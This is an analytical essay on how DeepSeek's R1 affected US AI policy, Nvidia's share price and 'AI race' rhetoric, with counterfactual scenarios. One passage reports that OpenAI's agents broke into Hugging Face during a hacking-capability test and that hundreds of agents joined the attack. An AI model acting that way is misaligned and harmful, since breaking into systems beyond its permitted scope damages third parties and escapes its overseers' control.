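Most of his speech was about regulation, especially in Europe. He complained about the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted to keep out competitors. He also promised to keep AI free of "ideological bias" and to protect American workers. Republicans had already promised lighter rules and AI free of left-wing ideas in their 2024 platform, so R1 isn't needed to explain those parts of the speech.

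One passage in Vance's speech may allude to DeepSeek. He warned against "cheap tech" that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, and added that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". Both remarks could describe a free Chinese chatbot. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) set the passage beside the news of R1 and the fall in Nvidia's share price. But Vance's examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, which Americans had worried about for years. He also called the United States "the leader in AI" and never suggested that its lead had shrunk. At most, R1 added a current example to the part of his speech about unreliable foreign technology.

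A US–China race doesn't explain how governments split over the summit's final declaration. About sixty countries and regional blocs signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans objected to the declaration's emphasis on international institutions and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain wanted more clarity about global governance and national security, and denied that it was following Washington.

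Some Europeans in Paris also framed AI as a race. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wanted Europe to have a place in the global AI race and said leadership was still "up for grabs". She announced a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money. Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in France, though he also told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward. R1 may have made Europeans more hopeful that a latecomer could catch up, but showing that it increased race framing would require comparing what European leaders said before and after late January.

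### Thirty-three parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses the largest collection of political speeches on AI and covers the relevant period, but it addresses a different question. The collection contains 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan. Speeches containing terms for AI or automation rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

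They report no break in early 2025, but they didn't test for one. They grouped speeches by year, so a jump in late January would be mixed with the rest of the year's speeches. Their statistical models also adjust for each year separately, which makes parties easier to compare but absorbs any shift that affected all countries in 2025, whether R1, Trump or ordinary growth in interest caused it.

Chueri and Törnberg studied in detail only the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. They used a language model to classify these speeches by whether they treated AI as a threat or an opportunity, and by what the speaker wanted to do about it. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the proposed responses, compared with 21.8% for regulation and restriction. This is good evidence that talk of growth was common across many countries. Politicians in the United States and Germany were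 among those most likely to see AI as an opportunity.

The study had no category for a race between countries. The closest topics came from a further, exploratory grouping of the speeches, in which competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8% of the talk of opportunity, and falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8% of the talk of threats. So a politician who feared losing to China could be counted as worried about AI. A much better test of DeepSeek's effect would be to count how often the same speeches described AI as a race each week, in countries whose governments did not change.

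### Why did only R1 cause such alarm?

The most useful comparison is with DeepSeek's own V3, which had free weights and the low training cost that later startled investors. Investors didn't sell Nvidia shares when V3 came out, so a cheap, open and capable Chinese model was not enough to cause a panic.

Another Chinese reasoning model drew little attention outside the field. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day as R1, and claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1. Unlike R1, Kimi k1.5 was not free to download.

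CSIS suggested that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the model releases around then, but offered no evidence beyond their timing. Chinese companies often try to finish projects before the Lunar New Year holiday, which fell on 29 January, so they could easily have released models in the same weeks without being told to.

| Release | What it shared with R1 | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
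| V3, December 2024 | Developer, training-cost figure and free weights | Not a reasoning model; came out over the holidays |
| Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | Release date and a claim to match o1 | No free weights |
| Qwen2.5-Max, 29 January 2025 | A Chinese developer, Alibaba, claiming results near the frontier | No free weights; came out after the market had fallen |
| Manus, March 2025 | Comparisons with DeepSeek in the press | An agent that carries out tasks online, built partly on an American model; by invitation at first |
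| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Free weights, low price and strong results | People already expected good Chinese models |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Developer | Long awaited; well behind the American frontier in a US government analysis |

No Chinese release later in 2025 caused a comparable market shock. When Siegler wrote *DeepSought* in January 2026, Nvidia's loss on 27 January 2025 was still the largest any company had suffered in a day.

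R1's impact therefore came from both its features and its timing. It had a low price, free weights and performance close to o1, and anyone could try it in a free phone app. It also became famous less than a week after the Stargate announcement, when investors had a particular reason to question spending on data centres. Investors had some of the same information from V3 a month earlier, but there was no app or comparison with o1 then, and Stargate was not in the news.

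R1 also had the advantage of being first. Once people knew that a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier, they learned much less from another model that did so. By January 2026 observers were waiting for V4 and arguing about how far behind China was. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put the gap at about six months, while Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the idea that China was behind a "fairy tale". In May, Axios reported a Commerce Department analysis that put V4 Pro, the larger version of the new model, about eight months behind. By then American officials were measuring Chinese progress, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying publicly that the United States was ahead.

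If alarm had depended mainly on what Chinese models could do, it should have grown as more people used them. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) cites about 700 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, more than any other open-weight family, a figure reported by Chinese state media. Yet in December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a share of the sales. It still withheld the newest chips, on the theory that China would come to rely on older American ones. Officials could believe in that strategy and still take Chinese AI seriously, but they did not act as if R1 had convinced them to cut off China's chip supply.

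### After the alarm

Nvidia's shares began to recover within a day. According to Siegler, they had regained most of the loss within a couple of weeks, though they stayed somewhat depressed until the summer. A year after the sell-off they were 58% higher, Insurance Journal reported. The data-centre spending cuts that investors had feared never came. Analysts in January 2026 expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend roughly $475 billion that year, and by the spring Tom's Hardware (2026) put their plans at about $725 billion. Hassabis, who competes with DeepSeek, called the response to it a "massive overreaction", but the spending figures support him on Nvidia's business.

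DeepSeek's app faded too, and a year after its peak it was outside the top 500 in Apple's American store.

Race framing remained common in Congress. In January 2026, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the United States was "in an AI arms race with China" while promoting a bill to relax environmental rules for refineries that process critical minerals. Roll Call called the remark routine, and another Republican, Blake Moore, worried that the phrase had become so common that members repeated it without any strategy. Andy Barr used the race to argue for more coal power, and the Democrat Gregory Meeks used it to attack the administration's chip sales to China.

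Investors concluded from R1 that companies would want fewer Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's sales soon showed otherwise. Politicians such as Barr and Meeks concluded that the United States was in a race with China. No comparable evidence could show them that there was no race, and they had little reason to stop saying there was one as Chinese models stayed close behind American ones.

The persistence of race framing is limited evidence about its cause. If the shift would not have happened without R1, race framing should have weakened once China's challenge seemed to fade, but the challenge never clearly faded. The administration also stayed in office, so an explanation based on the election predicts persistence too. And a short scare can leave lasting habits, so a politician who first called AI a race because of R1 might still be doing so in 2026. Race framing outlasted interest in DeepSeek, which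 shows that it no longer depended on DeepSeek, but it may have done so at first.

Politicians also shifted further than voters did. In a spring 2025 RAND survey cited by Roll Call, 37% of respondents rated American leadership in AI as critical. A year later, 80% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll said they were concerned about AI.

### Risk talk returns in 2026

Company leaders began to shift back towards emphasizing AI risk in 2026. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that would require AI developers to produce safety reports. They had a commercial reason, because similar laws in several large states would, according to Axios, give them something close to a single national standard. Still, OpenAI's support was a change from a year earlier, when Sam Altman testified in the Senate against government vetting.

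Events at American companies then made the dangers more concrete. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 9 September, according to Reuters (2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised to accept such evaluators at OpenAI, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

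Not every executive joined them. Mark Zuckerberg had written in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), and in September he suggested the industry didn't need to slow down. Yet Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

Trump continued to describe AI as a race. In September he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a statement also quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and he insisted that America was leading China. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

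His government also agreed to talk to China about the technology's dangers. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It is too early to know whether the talks will restrain either country. Bessent had said in May that an agreement on AI safety was possible only because the United States was ahead, so he used race framing to justify cooperation.

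The return of talk about AI risk makes it harder to attribute the executives' earlier change to R1. If a strong Chinese rival had kept them from supporting regulation in 2025, they should have stayed quiet in 2026, when American officials said the leading Chinese developer was only months behind. Several of them asked for rules anyway. R1 could still have influenced them earlier, because they may since have become more frightened of their own models than of China. The White House, which had committed to AI dominance before R1 became famous, changed its message least.

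## What would early 2025 have looked like without DeepSeek?

R1 and the new administration arrived in the same week. One way to separate their effects is to imagine January 2025 with one of four changes: R1 doesn't exist, the surprise comes later, an American company makes R1, or Kamala Harris becomes president.

### No R1

Suppose DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and then nothing important for the rest of 2025, because R1's training had gone wrong or DeepSeek's managers had thought the model unready. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek had an initial version of R1 a couple of months after OpenAI released o1, far sooner than Chinese companies had caught up with earlier American models. This is a fairly small change, since a project that moved so fast could easily have slipped. The scenario keeps everything that governments and companies had arranged by 23 January,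 including the Paris summit and the 180-day deadline for an action plan, and assumes that no other company causes a comparable shock.

This counterfactual also keeps V3, but that model seems to have made little impression in Washington. In From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, a writer who worked on AI policy in the city recalls hearing nobody there mention the company in 2024. Gregory Allen, a witness at the House hearing on DeepSeek, wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* in March 2025 that six months earlier, few people in the West apart from "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of it. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that DeepSeek surprised investors and the CIA but not Stanford's computer scientists. These are impressions, but they agree with one another and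 make it less likely that V3 influenced the Trump AI order.

The table shows what would probably have happened to each main event without DeepSeek. High confidence means roughly a nine in ten chance of being right, medium about two in three, and low only slightly better than even. These are all rough judgements.

| Event in 2025 | Without R1 | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the Biden AI order, 20 January | Unchanged | Trump had promised it since 2023 | High |
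| Stargate, 21 January | Unchanged | The partners had already signed their agreement | High |
| Trump AI order, 23 January | Unchanged | Trump signed it before the alarm, and few officials seem to have known about V3 | High |
| Market fall, 27 January | Unlikely | No other news that day suggested a collapse in demand for Nvidia's chips | High |
| Hawley's bill, 29 January | Later or weaker | DeepSeek explains the timing, but parts of the text may be older | Medium |
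| Vance's speech in Paris, February | Unchanged | He mostly attacked European regulation | High |
| House hearing on DeepSeek, April | Unlikely | DeepSeek was its subject | High |
| H20 restriction, April | Later or weaker | Lawmakers cited DeepSeek, but officials were already closing gaps in the controls | Low |
| Proposed moratorium on state AI laws, May | Unchanged | Companies wanted relief from hundreds of state bills | Medium |
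| AI Action Plan, July | Unchanged in date and main aims | Trump had already ordered a plan for American dominance | High |
| The plan's passage on open models | Later or weaker | R1 had exposed the problem it addresses | Medium |

The H20 restriction is the hardest to judge. Ajay Raju, a columnist for The American Bazaar, wrote that the July reversal was reportedly tied to trade negotiations, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to talks over rare earth minerals. If officials were willing to trade the chip for minerals in July, they may have been thinking about bargaining as early as April. In that case, R1 mattered less than the lawmakers' letters suggest.

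The open-model passage probably owes more to R1. By 10 February, three weeks after R1's release, Third Way was calling open-source AI "a national security imperative", arguing that Chinese models would otherwise spread through the world. The plan came out more than five months later. Without R1, the drafters would have had to base the same argument on V3 or Alibaba's Qwen models, and neither was famous in Washington by late April, when the draft was about three-quarters finished. They would probably still have supported open models, but for older reasons such as innovation and competition.

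Losing the House hearing would have made less difference than it might seem, because officials would still have received many of Tim Fist's recommendations. Fist, who testified for the Institute for Progress (IFP), told the subcommittee that he had drawn many of them from IFP's response to the White House's request for comments on the action plan. Without R1, though, he might not have proposed a team to test Chinese models.

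Race talk would have continued too. Ted Cruz had been warning about China since 2016, and Democrats had joined in before R1. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* quotes Harris promising in her debate with Trump to invest in American technology "so that we win the race on AI". Politicians would have lacked a famous Chinese company to name, and members of Congress who rarely thought about AI would have had less reason to start. The difference would have been greatest in late January and February, when R1 was in the news.

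Several analysts disagreed at the time about how much R1 had changed, but two saw little change in Washington. From the New World found that Washington's "pre-DeepSeek policy talking points stayed the same", with officials still fixed on export controls and infrastructure. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a university research group that opposes such controls, complained on 29 January that Washington was doubling down on policies that both Trump and Biden had pursued. Both had reason to stress how little the government had learned from R1, because each had a lesson it wanted the government to draw. But they described the same lack of movement even though they wanted different lessons drawn.

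Third Way expected more to change, predicting that safety rules would suffer. But the main federal rule was gone before R1 became famous, and Congress did not pass the moratorium that would have removed state rules. So events have not clearly confirmed the forecast, at least as a prediction about R1.

The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) called R1 a "gamechanger for the global AI arms race". *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, denied that R1 was a turning point in that competition. Both were judging how far China had caught up, rather than how Washington responded. R1 could have been a breakthrough for China without changing American policy.

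### A later surprise from another Chinese company

If another Chinese company would soon have caused the same alarm, R1 affected only when it happened. CSIS said R1 was not a Sputnik moment but warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one.

It would not have been hard for another company to build a reasoning model like DeepSeek's. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who thought it probably took a few months to copy o1 once a team had the idea. In an essay quoted in the same article, Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained that companies had only just begun training models to reason, so the training was still small-scale and cheap, and for a time several of them could build a good reasoning model if they had a strong base model.

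The other things that made R1 famous were harder to replace. Second Thoughts describes a "perfect storm" in which R1 cost about a thirtieth as much to use as o1, anyone could download it, and users enjoyed reading its reasoning, which OpenAI hid. R1 also came from a small team with a tiny reported budget, and people may have liked cheering for an underdog. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, both from January, did not have freely downloadable weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 combined free weights, low running costs and strong results in late April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did the same in July.

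This record suggests that Alibaba could have produced a comparable surprise by late April 2025. July, when Moonshot released K2, is the safer guess, because Alibaba was already a giant company and lacked DeepSeek's appeal as an underdog. Even July may be too early. Moonshot published K2's weights after seeing how the world received R1, and without that example it might have kept them private, as it had with k1.5. Other developers could also learn from the methods that DeepSeek published. Matching o1 would have impressed people less with each passing month, because American companies were moving ahead. OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, which Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, called "a far more powerful reasoning model".

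A later Chinese model also coincided with a sharp fall in share prices. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) compared the market's response to R1 with its response to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0% after R1 and 3.1% after K3.

Nvidia, though, fell 17.0% after R1 and only 4.6% after K3, when the biggest losers were two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (down 35.1%) and MiniMax (down 17.1%). Taboga attributes the difference to price. K3 cost roughly half as much per token (a word or part of a word) as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so investors had no reason to expect demand for chips to collapse. He warns that neither set of figures measures what a model caused. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were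 also revaluing chip stocks while a war between the United States and Iran flared up again.

So a release would have needed a low price to cause a surprise like R1's, and its effects on policy would have depended heavily on the month. If the alarm had come three months later, in late April, when Qwen3 came out, Vance would already have spoken in Paris. OpenAI would have sent its March submission without R1 as its "gauge" of the race, and would have needed another sign that China was catching up. The House subcommittee held its hearing ten weeks after the market fell, so at the same pace it would have met in early July. The AI Action Plan would have been about three-quarters written, with time to add a passage or two. A surprise in July, like K2's release, would have come too late to change almost anything.

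The moratorium is the exception, because a later alarm over R1 might have helped it. The House voted on 22 May, almost four months after the alarm, and by then speakers such as Cruz could discuss the race at length without mentioning DeepSeek. If the alarm had come in late April, it would have been less than a month old at the vote, and supporters of the moratorium might have used it to win votes that they couldn't win with a story from January.

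### An American R1

Kenan Malik traced the panic over R1 to fear of DeepSeek's Chinese origins, and thought that the same model from a US university would have caused no global tumult. He also wrote that the model's true impact was on the economics of AI. These claims are in tension, because investors who worried about cheap AI should have worried about it wherever it came from.

The share prices mostly fit the second claim. In Taboga's figures, the losses after R1 were concentrated among the companies that supply computing power for AI. Among the big American companies that buy AI chips, Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, while Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. If investors had mainly feared that China was overtaking America, they should have sold all four. K3 also came from China, and Nvidia fell much less after its release than after R1's.

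Yet investors had ignored a cheap American reasoning model the week before. Second Thoughts cites Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, who calculated that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was seven times cheaper than R1 and better in some ways. This supports Malik less than it seems to, because Google kept its weights private and a rich company can sell a product below cost. With R1, anyone could rent chips and run the model to see what it really cost, which Taboga notes limited its price. DeepSeek had also published a training cost of under $6 million. An American start-up releasing the same weights and cost figure would have given investors much the same information about Nvidia.

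Investors might also have taken longer to notice an American R1. Part of the DeepSeek story's appeal was that a Chinese company had succeeded despite American export controls, so it reached people who had no interest in the price of tokens. An American R1 would therefore probably still have caused a noticeable fall in Nvidia's shares, but a smaller one spread over more days.

Few American companies would have had a reason to build R1 as DeepSeek did. Stratechery points out that DeepSeek's engineers made choices that only make sense for a company restricted to the H800. With the better H100, they would probably have used more chips and done less of the painstaking work that made V3 so cheap. The imagined maker therefore has to be an American team short of chips, as Malik's university would be. This is the most artificial of the four histories, but it is still useful for asking which reactions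 depended on China.

Most of the political reactions to R1 depended on its being Chinese. If an American start-up had released it, Senator Josh Hawley would have had no Chinese model to cite in promoting his bill, and nobody would have proposed keeping R1 out of government offices as a foreign threat. R1 would not have set off the argument over whether chip controls worked, which The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) traces to the model's low cost. David Sacks could not have used R1 to justify revoking the Biden AI order. It might even have weakened his case, since an American start-up would have produced a world-class model while that order was in force.

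An American R1 could still have supported the race framing, because Chinese developers could have downloaded it and some officials already worried that China benefited from knowledge that Americans shared. Those officials might have used R1 to argue for restricting open models, the reverse of what the AI Action Plan recommended. People concerned about misuse would also have had a good example, because anyone could remove the safeguards from a model nearly as capable as OpenAI's best. If R1 had not come from China, it might have been debated mainly as a risk.

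### R1 under President Harris

In the last scenario, DeepSeek still releases R1, but a few hundred thousand votes change in November 2024 and Kamala Harris wins the presidency. Republicans still control both houses of Congress.

A counterfactual that changes the election's winner can reasonably keep R1's release as it was. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) mentions suggestions that DeepSeek timed the release for Trump's inauguration or to undercut Stargate, in which case a different winner might have changed the release too. But the inauguration would have been on 20 January whoever won. DeepSeek also released R1 a day before the Stargate announcement, so it could have aimed at Stargate only if it had advance notice.

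Several forecasts of a Harris presidency predate R1, so they weren't shaped by hindsight about it. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, predicted that either winner would make American dominance in AI a central aim. Harris had pledged to continue the commitments in the Biden AI order, according to the Center for American Progress Action, a Democratic-leaning campaign group that favoured her. Scientific American wrote that any president would almost certainly keep the chip controls. GZERO Media's *What Kamala Harris means for AI* also predicted that she would follow Biden on both the controls and the order.

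The Biden administration had already tightened controls on China and imposed safety reporting on American companies within about two months of an earlier Chinese surprise. In September 2023 Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Chinese-made chip was more advanced than many people in Washington had thought China could produce. Stratechery says that specialists had expected it but that the Biden administration was "totally blindsided", and connects the alarm to a dramatic expansion of the chip controls. The government restricted the H800 that October, and on October 30 Biden signed his AI order, which included the reporting requirement.

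The Biden administration's tightening of chip controls after Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in 2023 is the best available guide to how Harris would have responded to R1, but it is only one case. Officials had reasons besides the phone to restrict the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the earlier limits. Unlike R1, the phone did not cause a record stock market loss, and hardly anyone used it to argue against American safety rules.

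The people likely to advise Harris would have leaned the same way. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who worked on technology in the Biden White House, said that China had the engineers, power and capital and lacked only the hardware, which was why people like Amodei read DeepSeek as a reason to keep or strengthen the controls. Two Axios journalists who talked to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, shortly before the inauguration concluded that keeping America's lead in AI would dwarf the wartime effort to build the atom bomb, as the Atlantic Council reports. Harris would also have inherited Biden's diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Biden had announced it less than ten days before DeepSeek released R1, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

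Under a President Harris, R1 would very probably have led to tighter chip controls and more talk about China, and the Biden AI order would have stood. Republicans in Congress would have used Sacks's argument against the order, but they could not have repealed it over her veto without many Democratic votes. Her main safety concern might have shifted. At the London summit in 2023 she had asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his health cover was not "existential for him", as Fortune reported, so she already cared more about present harms than about loss of control. Chatham House had also warned that "talk of safety may give way to talk of security" whoever won, and R1 would have made that more likely.

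Combining the election with the presence or absence of R1 gives four possible versions of 2025:

| | Trump wins | Harris wins |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 is released** | Safety reporting ends; race talk gains a Chinese company to name; chip controls tighten, then loosen | Safety reporting continues; race talk grows, mainly about China; chip controls tighten |
| **No R1** | Safety reporting ends; race talk stays general; Congress does less about Chinese models | Safety reporting continues; chip controls expand gradually, as in 2024 |

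In this comparison, the election determines whether safety reporting survives, with or without R1. The inquiries into Chinese models depend on R1, but Congress would probably have held them under either president. So the changes that DeepSeek best explains did not require the new administration, and vice versa.

R1 and the change of administration reinforced each other in public argument. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* (2025) observed that technology executives had a financial interest in promoting an arms race and that the Trump administration was inclined to agree with them. Under Harris, the same executives could have cited R1 to ask for data centres, research money and chip controls, but a request to end safety testing would have been less welcome. Sam Altman might still have testified in May 2025 that America had to beat China, but he would have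 had much less to gain by calling government vetting disastrous. The open-model passage probably also needed both, because it combined the problem R1 had revealed with the administration's wish to spread American technology around the world.

Trump seems to have weakened DeepSeek's effect on chip policy. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" (quoted by the Internet Governance Project, February 2025). Others had expected him to be tougher. The analyst Ed Mills said of the crackdown on China, "I think Trump doubles down" (CNN, carried by Egypt Independent). Robert Trager of Oxford told Fortune (2025) that the White House would probably keep the controls on the most powerful chips, partly because DeepSeek had admitted that a lack of chips was its biggest bottleneck. A Harris administration would have been less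 likely to restrict the H20 and then reverse itself within months, so R1 might have changed chip policy more under Harris than under Trump.

### Small changes and hindsight

Small changes can have large effects that are easy to miss, and R1 may have had one at Meta. Sherwood News reports that R1 sent executives there into a panic and set off an internal race to add reasoning to their next model, Llama 4. After Llama 4 launched poorly, Mark Zuckerberg assembled an expensive new "superintelligence" team. He might have done the same without R1. If not, hiring, spending and lobbying across the American industry would also have been different by the summer, and the table of events includes none of those differences.

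This objection barely affects the table's first three rows. Trump and the Stargate partners acted within three days of R1's release, and too little could have happened in that time to change their minds. The objection matters more for the AI Action Plan, because much could have changed in the six months before it came out, though its date and main aims were set early. The H20 row was already close to a guess.

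The delayed-surprise scenario is the most open to doubt, because it depends on predicting how people would have reacted to a model that never existed. Even experts failed to predict the reaction to R1. Thompson wrote about R1 on 21 January and mentioned its low cost, but admitted on the 27th that he had "totally failed to anticipate" the reaction. He had made the same mistake with Huawei's phone. A rival Chinese model in April could have gone almost unnoticed or caused more trouble than R1.

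A different problem for the American R1 is that hindsight probably makes DeepSeek's nationality look more important to the market fall than it was. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. A retrospective from Tufts University adds that the cost of using AI was collapsing across the industry and DeepSeek was only one example. Investors didn't know this in January 2025, when cheaper AI was a sensible reason to doubt Nvidia's prospects. Someone who knows it now may wrongly conclude that only fear of China could have made them sell.

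Trump's election makes his policies look inevitable, and it can make Harris's look more certain than they were, because she never had to carry them out. She would have faced a Republican Congress, an industry that had chosen speed in 2024, and a month of headlines about a Chinese rival. She might have traded some reporting rules for research funding or stricter chip controls. The Biden AI order would almost certainly have survived 20 January under her, and there is perhaps a two in three chance that its reporting requirement would have lasted through all of 2025.
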